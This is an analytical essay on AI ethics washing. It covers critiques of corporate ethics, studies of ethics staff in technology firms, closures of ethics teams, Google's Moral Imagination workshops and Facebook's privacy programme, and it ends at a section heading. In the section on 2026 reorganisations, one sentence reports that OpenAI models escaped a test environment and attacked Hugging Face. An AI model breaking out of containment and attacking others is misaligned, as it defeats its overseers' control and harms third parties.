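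The omnibus kept the existing bans and added a ninth, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. Her complaint is nearly the opposite of Metzinger's, even though they sound alike. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and she wanted the EU to fix them.

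The 16-month delay for stand-alone systems is much longer than the pause in the expert group. The public case for the delay rested on missing standards, simplification and competitiveness, and voluntary ethics had little to do with it. So there are other ways to delay regulation, and they may well work better than an ethics debate.

### Replies to the charge

Some critics have gone from saying that companies misuse ethics to saying that ethics is worthless. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this "ethics bashing". She argues that these critics reduce moral philosophy to public relations or to structures such as ethics boards, treat it as a rival to political organising, and dismiss it as an ivory-tower pursuit. She defends ethics as a mode of inquiry that people can use to compare policies and question any practice, including self-regulation.

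Biopolitical Philosophy's blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) is an example of what she means. It describes AI ethicists as recruits to a "propaganda mill" and calls it ridiculous to assume that technology capitalists have a legitimate interest in ethics. Many companies may have no such interest, but that doesn't show whether moral philosophy is useful. The complaint that a company rubber-stamps harmful products is itself a moral judgement, and someone has to work out which products are harmful.

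Bietti's reply works against this kind of criticism but barely touches Metzinger or Wagner. Wagner wanted better ethics alongside law. Metzinger asked for binding rules and also for a European ethics hub with a network across the continent's universities. (He represented the European University Association in the group, so he was hardly a neutral judge of where the money should go.)

van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, agrees with Bietti that a company's use of ethics is different from ethics itself, but he thinks philosophers share some of the blame. Much of AI ethics consists of lists of principles, which are easy to publish and hard to enforce, and companies can pick the ones that restrict them least. He would rather start from questions about a particular situation, drawing on the political philosopher Raymond Geuss. Who is doing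 what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act, and with whom? What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate? He also recommends studying stories of people who have tried to change technology companies.

Van Maanen accepts the charge and tries to explain why ethics is so easy to misuse. The expert group's work partly supports his explanation, because the group kept the abstract principles and dropped the list of forbidden uses. But Metzinger and Bergmann had already done something close to what he recommends, by asking which particular uses were intolerable, and they still lost. A better method would probably not have saved the list in a group where half the members came from industry.

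*Against the Conflation of Corporate Strategy, Ethics, and the Politics of AI* (2023), a reply to van Maanen, doubts that ethics is the problem. Lists of ethical principles can be useful, particularly to developers who want guidance before any law exists, but how much they achieve depends on whether anyone can enforce them.

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt considers disdain for ethics washing justified, but thinks it can encourage "us-washing", a flattering picture in which AI is bad and the rest of us are innocent. His example is a note he saw taped to a station cash register, telling staff to smile when they gave change. People were treating each other as instruments of customer satisfaction long before they built chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved, and consumers as well as producers have an appetite for this.

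Harcourt's point concerns the moral assumptions behind the charge but does not affect the charge itself. People who enjoy talking to chatbots may share responsibility for what chatbots are like, but they had no say in whether the guidelines kept their red lines.

Critics face a more awkward question about their own funding. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) observe in *Economies of Virtue* that AI ethics often depends financially on the companies it tries to hold to account, and admit that the subject's appeal to funders helped their own project. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, though it says it still argued for the red lines.

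## Ethics staff inside technology companies

Many technology companies employ full-time ethics staff. These employees can object much earlier than an outside board can, because they can read design documents and talk to engineers long before the company announces anything. But they depend on the company for their salaries and seldom have the authority to delay a product.

### Ethics owners and ethics entrepreneurs

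In corporate jargon, the "owner" of a project is the person responsible for it across several departments. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) applied the word to people who have this kind of responsibility for ethics. They interviewed 17 people from well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and also drew on observations from their own fieldwork. All but two of the interviewees had some responsibility for ethics in their job.

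Companies created most of these roles in response to public criticism. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the critics were objecting partly to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented technologists can judge almost any problem, that technology can solve it, and that the market will reward the best solution. The ethics owners had to work within the same beliefs, so they tended to produce tools engineers already liked, such as checklists and software for measuring bias. Metcalf and colleagues worry that these tools create an "illusion of completion", in which the ethical work seems finished. A checklist might require engineers to test a model for bias without requiring anyone to consider whether the company should build it.

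In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when these employees try to change a product. They carried out 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours observing industry events. They called their subjects "ethics entrepreneurs", after a sociological term for people who try to establish a new practice inside an organisation. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, but the workers lacked a budget, a fixed place in the development process, and the right to insist on changes, so they had to win support one person at a time. One worker would find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results to it.

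Whether a product team dealt with a problem raised by an ethics worker depended heavily on who was on the team and how well they got on with that worker. Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling and consider "ethics washing" too simple a label, since ethics workers did get some changes made.

Neither sample is representative. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The people who talked may have been unusually frustrated, but those with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk.

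Employees in another study were much more positive. For *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 people at five British technology firms, who said that company values helped them behave well when the company practised them. The researchers recruited the firms through personnel departments and senior directors, which probably favoured firms with something to be proud of. The findings are also compatible with the American ones, because a good company culture could help employees be honest with customers without giving ethics reviewers any power over launch dates.

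### From a memo to a launch

In 2022 Microsoft was preparing to release Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn written prompts into pictures. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a memo about the tool by Microsoft's ethics and society team. Testers had found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale to anyone who searched for their name.

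The most obvious way such a memo can fail is by arriving too late. Executives set launch dates, and product managers control the time and money that any change would need. Interviewees in Ali and colleagues' study said that they could shape a product if they saw it at the design stage, but that teams often consulted them after training the model. At that point, a serious objection means a delay. In October 2022 John Montgomery, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, told the company's ethics and society team that top executives were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. That schedule might have left time for a filter for artists' names, but probably not for a marketplace.

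Even when ethics staff object in time, their objections have to compete with the company's measures of success, such as revenue and monthly users. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence of that. When another interviewee recommended tools for checking fairness, engineers asked him whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, a question that often had no good answer.

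Ethics workers therefore learn to describe their concerns as something the company already measures. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. The Microsoft memo similarly warned of "negative PR" and damage to the brand, as well as harm to artists. This approach is sensible, but it changes the objection. If the problem is bad publicity, its size depends on how loudly artists complain, and the company could respond with a better press statement.

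Some harms are also harder to express this way than others. Moss and Metcalf (2020) point out that ethics owners are supposed to consider everyone a product affects, but only have information about their company's users. For example, an artist whose style Bing can copy may never have used Bing. Metcalf also said at a seminar, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), that ethics owners find it easier to argue for limiting a product's harms than for changes that would benefit users.

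Reorganisations also disrupt everybody's work, but they are especially bad for people who rely on persuasion, because they have to persuade each new manager or product team again. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 employees at its peak in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022, the same month that Bing Image Creator launched in its first few countries, left it with about seven.

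Someone who has failed to persuade a product team can still appeal to senior managers or go public, but may damage their career by doing so. Companies tend to promote people for launching products and improving metrics. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the ethics programme at his previous company, and left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Others said the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) similarly found more strain among women and racial minorities whose colleagues implicitly expected them to speak up for inclusion. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons the researchers dispute.

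Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the image tool without adopting either of the team's proposals. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made some other change, in which case the memo had an effect, but a smaller one than the team wanted. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the obstacles mattered most.

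A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process, in which product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve the product. This process makes it harder for teams to consult the ethics staff too late, and no single employee has to volunteer to hold up a product. The interviewees who described such a process mostly liked it. Interviewees generally had mixed feelings about checklists, but they thought a checklist could at least bring a product to an expert's attention.

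### Moral stress in a European city

The profit motive does not seem to explain all of this. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) studies a large European city government, which has no shareholders and had put real effort into ethics. The city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data, then spent five years trying to put it into practice. Its in-house ethics experts designed a toolkit for workshops in which a technical team states its project's purpose, connects the project to the manifesto's values, scores itself on each value, and plans how to reduce the risks. The team then picks one member, whom the paper calls the Ethics Owner, to keep the process going.

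Rattay spent five weeks in person with two of the city's technical teams and attended meetings online before and after. The researchers held 13 formal interviews and sat in on 45 meetings. Their paper focuses on a team of five that kept using the toolkit.

The workshops affected this team's work. Its Ethics Owner, whom the paper calls Nadine, turned ideas from the workshops into tasks on the backlog, the list from which the team chose its work every three weeks. She said this was the only way to get them done. For example, while building a route planner for people with mobility impairments, the team thought of designing for a second type of user with more complicated needs. Nadine wrote the task so that it required a designer, because she worried that somebody would otherwise forget.

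The workshops also made the team anxious. Psychologists use the term moral stress for the anxiety people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. Nadine said the title of Ethics Owner felt heavy. The team had built a model to help wheelchair users by measuring the usable width of pavements. They then realised the city could use it to fine people for badly parked bicycles without making the pavements more accessible. Nadine also worried that a good route planner would take pressure off the city to fix its streets. The team could raise these problems, but managers and politicians made the decisions.

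Rattay and colleagues argue that moral stress is an unavoidable consequence of ethics interventions, and that it can explain why so many of them fail. The first claim is fairly convincing, since the team they studied was kind, committed and officially supported, and its members were still stressed. The second needs more evidence, because the team kept using the toolkit despite the stress, and the paper contains little about teams that gave up.

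### The closures at Meta and Microsoft

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team had more than 20 members, including engineers and people with backgrounds in ethics and civil rights, and it advised product teams on possible harms to society. For instance, it advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer. Fortune (2022) linked the closure to cost-cutting as profits shrank. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* reported that most members moved to other teams and that Meta said it remained "committed to the team's goals". According to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team* (2022), Meta reasoned that teams devoted to specific issues would make better use of the resources.

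Microsoft gave a similar explanation when it shrank its ethics and society team in October 2022. Montgomery told the staff that the team was not going away but "evolving", and that more of the work would move into the product teams. Most members transferred to other parts of the company. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was closing the team as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

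Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules on AI. The company said that the number of people working on responsible AI, in that office and across its product teams, had grown over the previous six years. Former members of the closed team replied that someone had to show designers how to apply the rules. One said that people would read the office's principles and not know what to do with them.

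By the test of organisational power that Biddle and colleagues propose, neither team could have been very central, since each company closed its team and kept releasing products. The teams may still have achieved something, and their work may have continued after they closed.

### Reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI appointed a head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. She left at the end of July 2026. *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (Irish Times, 2026) counted her departure among several prominent exits within a few weeks. OpenAI praised her work and said it would no longer have a single chief ethics officer, according to *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), an article from Tencent's research institute.

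OpenAI also reorganised its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in separate teams now hold much of the responsibility.

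In August 2026, Google was preparing to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's access. These were predictions, but they are understandable, because a team that reviews models needs to see them early, and people who work next to lobbyists may find it harder to put bad news in writing.

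News reports probably exaggerate the trend, because closing a team is a story and slowly hiring reviewers is not.

### Checking whether product teams took over

The companies' usual explanation, that responsibility now lies with the product teams, has some basis. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study wanted to be involved earlier, and members of a product team are there from the start. Nadine could put tasks on the backlog because she was part of the team. But a member of a product team often answers to the person responsible for the launch date, and teams may miss a problem that affects several products. Spreading responsibility can also mean automating some of it, as Meta has done with parts of its risk review.

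A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches. He said ethical issues rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

If responsibility really has moved, a company should be able to say who in each product team now has it, how much of their working time it takes, and whether they can delay a launch. Microsoft's claim about growing numbers is relevant but doesn't show whether these people can delay a launch. They would also need training and support. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and Selbst (2026) reviewed about five years of research and found that practitioners still had limited training and uneven support from their organisations.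 Two of the three work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

The best evidence would be a record of the concerns staff raised before and after an ethics team closed, including when each was raised, who decided how to respond, and what changed in the product. A sharp fall in changes and delays after the closure would suggest that nobody had taken over the team's work, unless the company had also started building safer products. Performance reviews would also help, because they could show whether product managers' bonuses depend only on launches, which would give them little reason to welcome objections.

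Companies rarely publish anything like this. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies also don't often talk about products they decided not to launch. Outsiders therefore probably miss some of the cases in which ethics staff succeeded. An independent researcher with access to the records could count both kinds of case.

Asking product managers takes much less effort. Ali and colleagues contacted ten whom they knew at large technology companies, and six replied. Only one of the six had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and drawn from personal contacts, but a larger survey could ask product managers who handles ethical concerns on their team and what happened to the most recent concern.

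## Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Between 2019 and 2025, Google held more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people from product and research teams. The workshops were meant to reach employees who would not ask the company's ethics team for advice because they had never heard of it. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) explains how the workshops ran and describes 24 ways they could fail. Arguably the most serious is co-optation. Facilitators win engineers' trust partly by showing that ethics can serve the engineers' goals, and facilitators who do this too well may end up endorsing goals they should have questioned.

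The programme takes its name from an idea in the work of the philosopher John Dewey and the business ethicist Patricia Werhane. It defines moral imagination as the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited, and to imagine other views that reveal new options or considerations. Werhane argued that people in organisations often act badly because they have framed a problem too narrowly, rather than because they have broken a rule. For example, engineers who see their job as making a delivery app faster may never consider how the speed affects couriers.

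Google already had ethics training and boards that reviewed projects. But *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) argued that such boards mostly act late in development, and that training one employee does not prepare that person to persuade a whole team. Google's teams were largely free to work out what to build before they took a proposal to senior managers. The programme therefore tried to change the habits of whole teams, preferably before their plans were settled.

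### One workshop from start to finish

Teams volunteer for the programme through a team lead, product manager or other member. The facilitators first meet that person to discuss the project, agree on the workshop's aims and find out about any tensions in the team. They then write a "technomoral scenario", a story about a future in which the team's technology raises ethical problems. The workshop takes one or two days. The facilitators recommend groups of 8 to 16, because larger teams sometimes took part less fully and made more superficial commitments.

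In the first phase, called Reflect, participants examine their assumptions and act out a scenario. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample scenario set in 2034. A company in Dublin has learned to move rain clouds by manipulating air pressure, and with the United Nations' backing it brings rain to Dryland, a country in drought. Six weeks later, the downpours have swept away Dryland's topsoil, a nearby area is getting much less rain, and honeybees are disappearing from neighbouring Beeland. Participants prepare for a mock public hearing as Beeland's farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the UN's spokesperson or the company's engineers. Having to explain to angry farmers why nobody consulted them may help participants see whom their own project has left out.

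The sample uses an invented technology, but the workshops extend the team's own technology into the future. In the second phase, Articulate, the team discusses the values at stake, whose interests the technology affects, the team's responsibilities and what it is unsure about. Facilitators offer words such as "autonomy" and "dignity" to people who have an intuition but can't express it in technical vocabulary.

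The last phase, Action, produces Responsibility Objectives, which are specific commitments to investigate something, change a design or add a review. The team writes them into documents it already uses, such as its Objectives and Key Results (a list of goals with measurable signs of progress) or a Product Requirements Document (a description of what a product must do).

Suppose a team is building a feature that guesses users' moods from their typing to time an app's notifications. During the role-play, an engineer speaking as a depressed user might point out that the best moment for the app is when she is least able to put down her phone. The team might then commit to testing the feature with vulnerable users before launch. The facilitators later check, where possible, whether a team kept its commitments, but they have not collected this information systematically.

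### Epistemic trust

Many engineers expect little from a day-long ethics workshop. Lange and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lee and others, which found that engineers rarely discussed ethics unprompted, even where people talked openly about technical matters. When researchers prompted them, the engineers often deferred to managers or the legal system.

Philosophers use "epistemic trust" for a person's willingness to treat what someone else tells them as reliable and relevant. Lange and colleagues apply the term to workshops, where it means how much engineers think the workshop, its facilitators and its content are worth taking seriously. In their model, a well-designed workshop earns this trust, trust leads people to engage, and engagement produces better ethical reasoning and follow-through. Epistemic trust is different from feeling safe to speak, since an engineer might be comfortable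 saying anything in front of her colleagues and still think the workshop is a waste of time.

The model has five dimensions of trust, and Lange and colleagues found 20 failures that each belong mainly to one of them.

| Dimension | What engineers need to believe | How a workshop can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion bears on their project | It feels like a punishment; the concepts stay abstract; the scenario doesn't fit the project; talk drifts to personal values |
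| Inclusivity | Everyone can speak and disagree | Senior people dominate; the team agrees too quickly; people resist the role-play |
| Agency | The ethical questions are theirs to answer | They only listen; they pass responsibility to others; the problem is too simple or too complex; the facilitators are too rigid; the facilitators are too loose |
| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | They get the technology wrong; technical or philosophical jargon takes over; they seem naive about business; a challenge comes across as an attack |
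| Alignment | Ethics supports their work | Ethics looks like an obstacle; deadlines win; the facilitators and the team want different things; the insights never reach the project's plans |

The facilitators learned some of these lessons from their own mistakes. In early workshops they used too much philosophical vocabulary, and participants who had once taken a philosophy course often doubted that any of it was relevant to their jobs. In another workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the architecture of the team's system. Team members exchanged glances, and several visibly withdrew. A colleague who knew the technology better admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still held, which re-engaged the team.

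In one workshop, inclusivity failed when a senior manager took over the conversation early. He presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions the team had already made, and addressed his remarks to the facilitators. During time meant for individual reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat. The junior members mostly kept quiet. The facilitators changed the next exercise so that people wrote down their answers before anyone spoke. They also invited junior members to speak by name and gently interrupted the manager when he spoke for others. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged what he had said.

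Four more failures involve two dimensions at once, so a facilitator who fixes one problem may cause another. A facilitator with a strong technical background gains authority but may accept the engineers' view of the project too readily. An expert can also silence people who defer to expertise. Calling on quiet participants gave them a chance to speak but sometimes produced only reluctant, minimal answers. The fourth failure is co-optation.

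The list of failures seems useful to anyone planning a workshop, even if the model behind it is wrong. The model would be hard to test as it stands, because the signs of trust overlap with its supposed effects. For example, follow-up action by the team is treated as both a sign of alignment and a result of trust. A researcher could separate the two by surveying participants at the end of the workshop, before they can act, and then checking whether the teams that reported more trust did more afterwards.

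### How alignment can become endorsement

If a facilitator tells the team with the mood-guessing feature that nobody should build such a thing, the engineers might well decide that the facilitator doesn't understand their work and stop listening. They are much more likely to listen to a facilitator who says that people will trust the feature more if they can switch it off. The team adds the switch, everyone leaves feeling that the day was worthwhile, and the feature ships. This is a real improvement and may even be the right result, but the team now also has a reason to feel good about a product it never seriously questioned.

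Lange and colleagues acknowledge that if people interpret alignment as endorsement of a team's existing objectives, trust can legitimise those objectives. Ethics that is always "good for the product" may lose its ability to challenge the product's direction. In group interviews, the facilitators described this as a persistent tension in the programme.

Lange and colleagues found that when a team put its Responsibility Objectives into planning documents, the concerns kept coming up in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion "typically left little trace". Nadine relied on her team's backlog in the European city government for the same reason. People with a deadline work from the plan, so a concern missing from it is addressed only if somebody remembers it.

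However, a concern can enter the plan only as something a team can finish. "Should an app guess people's moods at all?" has no completion date, so a team might replace it with "Test the off switch with 50 users by June". After the test, the team can mark the objective as complete and may never return to the original question. Lange and colleagues warn that the process can domesticate ethical commitments into "manageable deliverables". The result may be the illusion of completion that Metcalf and colleagues feared from checklists, and the team may be more attached to this checklist because it wrote the items itself.

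Teams could write objectives that preserve more of the original concern. The mood-guessing team might commit to dropping the feature if depressed users in the test find it much harder to stop using the app. It might also commit to presenting the case against the launch to a named executive. Both objectives are easy to track and leave open the possibility that the product will not ship. Lange and colleagues do not report how many objectives had conditions like these.

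One of their examples shows how fragile the objectives can be. A team working on a feature for business customers drafted its objectives shortly before a corporate restructuring changed the project's scope, and eventually shelved them. The team had also made a presentation to circulate around the company and an internal website for discussing the ethical issues. Both survived, and adjacent teams took an interest in the presentation. Lange and colleagues regard this as a sign that the workshop's effect was resilient. A less flattering interpretation is that only the material that committed nobody to anything survived. The presentation might still have influenced the adjacent teams, but nobody has shown that it did.

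### Earlier warnings about responsible innovation

Scholars of responsible innovation had raised similar concerns before Google's programme began. In *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, van Oudheusden (2014) argued that the field paid too much attention to good discussion and too little to power. People who call for everyone to participate often say little about who sets the terms of a discussion, what happens when interests conflict, and who has to act on the result.

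His main example was NanoSoc, a project in Flanders, Belgium, that started in 2006. Social scientists brought together nanotechnology researchers, citizens and others to discuss which developments were likely and which were desirable. They hoped that researchers at two centres would build society's needs into their research strategies. The organisers assumed that participants would cooperate, and kept appealing to them to do so when participants disagreed about the purpose of the discussions. Some participants thought the public mainly needed educating about science, which was nearly the opposite of what the organisers believed.

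Some of the scientists were very enthusiastic, but van Oudheusden concluded that NanoSoc had "no tangible effect" on strategic decisions at the two centres. This is an informed judgement, as there was no formal follow-up study, though the organisers themselves acknowledged the lack of impact as a shortcoming. He suggested that NanoSoc had little effect because the organisers had not paid enough attention to what decision-makers wanted in the short term, and because they had focused on laboratory scientists when other people made the larger decisions.

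The first reason suggests that alignment can be useful as well as dangerous. NanoSoc seems to have had too little of it, and its results led to nothing, while a Google workshop with too much may get its results into every planning document without troubling anyone. Van Oudheusden advised discussing power openly, for example by asking participants what they have at stake and whether they feel that somebody is dominating the discussion. He also wanted advocates of responsible innovation to learn to use political influence.

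Organisations can also contain criticism by giving the critic a role. Lange and colleagues draw on research by Balmer and others about social scientists who worked with synthetic biologists in Britain. The biologists and institutions around them tended to cast the social scientists as representatives of the public, as people who foretell problems, or as critics. Few managed to become equal partners in producing knowledge. If an ethicist's job is to predict trouble, everyone else can listen politely and carry on, much as a family might treat an uncle who always says it will rain. Balmer, Calvert, Marris and colleagues (2016), in *Five Rules of Thumb for Post-ELSI Interdisciplinary Collaborations*, therefore recommended, among other things, that collaborators talk openly about the goals they do not share. (ELSI stands for "ethical, legal and social issues", an older approach in which ethicists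 often commented on science from outside.)

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) warned of a kind of co-optation that affects entire fields of technology. Responsible innovation, they argued, can become a way of deciding how to carry out a plan that powerful organisations have already chosen, when it should also help people choose between plans. The dilemma, described by the scholar David Collingridge, is that people can still change a technology early in its development but don't know enough about the harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's advice included keeping several options open, which is hard to do in a workshop about a single product.

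The rain scenario illustrates the concern, because the hearing takes place after the company has launched its system, and the instructions for most roles are about repairing the damage and consulting people better in future. The notes for facilitators do discuss whether the people affected should have been able to refuse. Lange and colleagues also say that workshops invite teams to ask whether they are solving the right problem and whether they should abandon some aims. But none of the five episodes in their paper ends with a team abandoning a product.

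### Four safeguards against co-optation

Lange and colleagues propose nine design principles for workshops. Five are to tailor the content to the project, use facilitators who understand both ethics and engineering, explain the purpose of role-play, agree on goals openly, and connect the results to the team's planning documents. They rely mainly on the other four when discussing co-optation.

Non-adversarial framing means presenting a workshop as a joint exploration that the team has chosen. This probably stops it from becoming a compliance ritual in the usual sense, since no official requires the team to complete a form. It does much less to prevent co-optation, because facilitators following this principle present ethics as a resource for achieving a team's objectives, which creates that risk. Voluntary participation also lets the teams with the most troubling products stay away.

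Deliberative ownership makes participants responsible for the conclusions, while facilitators mostly ask questions. An engineer who raises a worry herself cannot dismiss it as something only the ethicist cares about. But she may be reluctant to reach a conclusion that would end her own project, and some decisions are not hers to make. Participants sometimes answered an ethical question with "that's a policy decision" or said that lawyers would have to be involved. Lange and colleagues classify this as deflecting responsibility and advise facilitators to bring the team back to what it can influence. This is sensible when engineers are making excuses, but when the decision does belong to someone else, the team stops discussing the biggest question, and the person who could answer it may never hear it.

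The most direct safeguard is benevolent challenge, in which facilitators question a team's assumptions while keeping its goodwill. Its weakness is that the facilitators work for the same company as the participants. One facilitator described the skill as "earning the right to push back", but a facilitator who has earned that right may still not want to suggest that the team abandon a year's work. It would help to know how often facilitators questioned whether a product should exist, and what the teams did next.

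Structured voice distribution means organising the discussion so that everyone speaks and feels free to disagree. The workshop with the domineering manager is the best evidence for it, because the change in format brought out criticism that he had been suppressing. Lange and colleagues do not say whether the team acted on that criticism, and the manager presumably kept his position. The method also gives speaking time only to people in the room. An engineer who plays a farmer can learn a lot, but a real farmer might reject a compromise that the engineer finds reasonable.

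Lange and colleagues elsewhere list goal transparency as a partial remedy for co-optation, but it is not one of these four. It may deserve more weight. Before a workshop, facilitators could ask the team lead to agree that participants may recommend stopping the project. If the lead agrees, nobody can later say that such a recommendation was outside the workshop's scope. If the lead refuses, the facilitators know in advance that they are there to improve the product and can describe the workshop honestly.

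Lange and colleagues write that conflicts between profit and social values need governance beyond the scope of a workshop. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) similarly argues that, in addition to tools for individual use, technology workers need changes in organisational processes, communities of fellow advocates, and law and policy.

They also claim, more modestly, that trust within teams is necessary but not sufficient for responsible innovation. This may still be too strong, since a review board with a veto could stop a dangerous product even if the product's engineers thought the board was ridiculous. Trust is more plausibly necessary for the parts that nobody can be ordered to do, such as noticing a problem no reviewer has thought of.

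### Missing evidence about outcomes

Nobody has formally evaluated whether the workshops change products. In 2023, Lange and colleagues wrote that they were pursuing a study of the method's efficacy in other work, and that the programme had a research track for measuring it. Their 2026 paper reports that they have not formally evaluated outcomes, and that they have little evidence about long-term effects and no systematic data on whether teams carried out their objectives. They call the failure modes and design principles "practitioner hypotheses", which seems fair.

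The research was fairly careful for its purpose. Lange observed ten workshops without taking part and interviewed facilitators and some of the participants. The researchers analysed a varied selection of workshops in detail, checked the others for the same patterns, and searched for incidents that did not fit them. These methods are good for finding out why a discussion went badly, but much less suited to finding out what happened to a product six months later.

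The teams had also volunteered, so they were probably more open to ethics than most. This makes the failures more convincing, because they occurred under favourable conditions, and the successes less convincing, because teams that volunteer might build safer products even without a workshop.

All seven authors had ties to Google during the research. Three still work for Google or Google DeepMind and own stock in Alphabet, its parent company, as part of their standard pay. Another three did the work while at Google, and Lange did part of his as a visiting researcher there. They disclose these ties and say that they cannot rule out self-serving bias by the facilitators. The paper is not simply promotional, since it lists 24 ways the programme can fail, but most of these concern things that better facilitation might fix. People who run workshops can readily notice a bad scenario, but they are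 less well placed to notice, or publish, that executives ignored the results.

A company could test such a programme fairly easily. If more teams asked for a workshop than the facilitators could handle, the company could choose by lottery which teams went first. Outsiders who did not know the lottery results could then compare the teams' plans and products after six months. This would avoid the problem that volunteers differ from other teams, but it would not show what happens when workshops are compulsory.

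### Researchers who stay in the laboratory

Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR, takes a slower approach. A social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory for weeks or months and regularly asks its researchers a structured set of questions about the decisions they are making. A researcher choosing between two materials, for instance, might have to explain what the options are, what matters in choosing between them, and who might care about the result. These conversations happen while the choice is still open, so the researcher can act on them right away.

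According to Lange and colleagues, STIR studies in a range of laboratories have documented "modulations", which are changes in what researchers consider or do as a result of these conversations. They also cite a 2018 study by Flipse and van de Loo, which found such changes even when the engagement was much shorter. This is better evidence of influence than Google's programme has produced, since someone was there to record the decisions. But a chemist who merely starts thinking about waste counts as a modulation, even though the waste doesn't change until she does something about it, such as switching to a less toxic solvent.

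An embedded researcher usually sees small decisions about experiments and designs. NanoSoc also worked with scientists at research centres but did not affect the centres' strategies. The two findings are compatible, because a scientist may be free to choose a solvent without having a say in the laboratory's purpose. Google's engineers probably have more freedom than that, at least early in a project, but there is not yet evidence from the workshops of how they use it.

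Lange and colleagues suggest that long placements may be impractical in a company, and a researcher who spends three months with one team reaches fewer people than a two-day workshop does. A company could combine the two by running workshops widely and then placing researchers with a few teams. The researchers could record whether a Responsibility Objective changed a design, became a formality, or was dropped in the next reorganisation.

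## Facebook's privacy programme under two federal orders

Unlike Google's workshops, which teams chose to attend, Facebook's privacy programme has been mandatory since 2012. An order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers, required the company to run the programme and have an outside firm assess it. In 2017 that firm, the accountancy PwC, judged the programme effective over a two-year period in which Facebook's executives had learned that a political consultancy had improperly obtained data on millions of users. PwC could reach this verdict without making an error because it tested Facebook's controls against criteria that Facebook had chosen. A stricter order took effect in 2020, and the first assessor under it was more critical. In 2025 the company, by then called Meta, planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

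### The 2012 order

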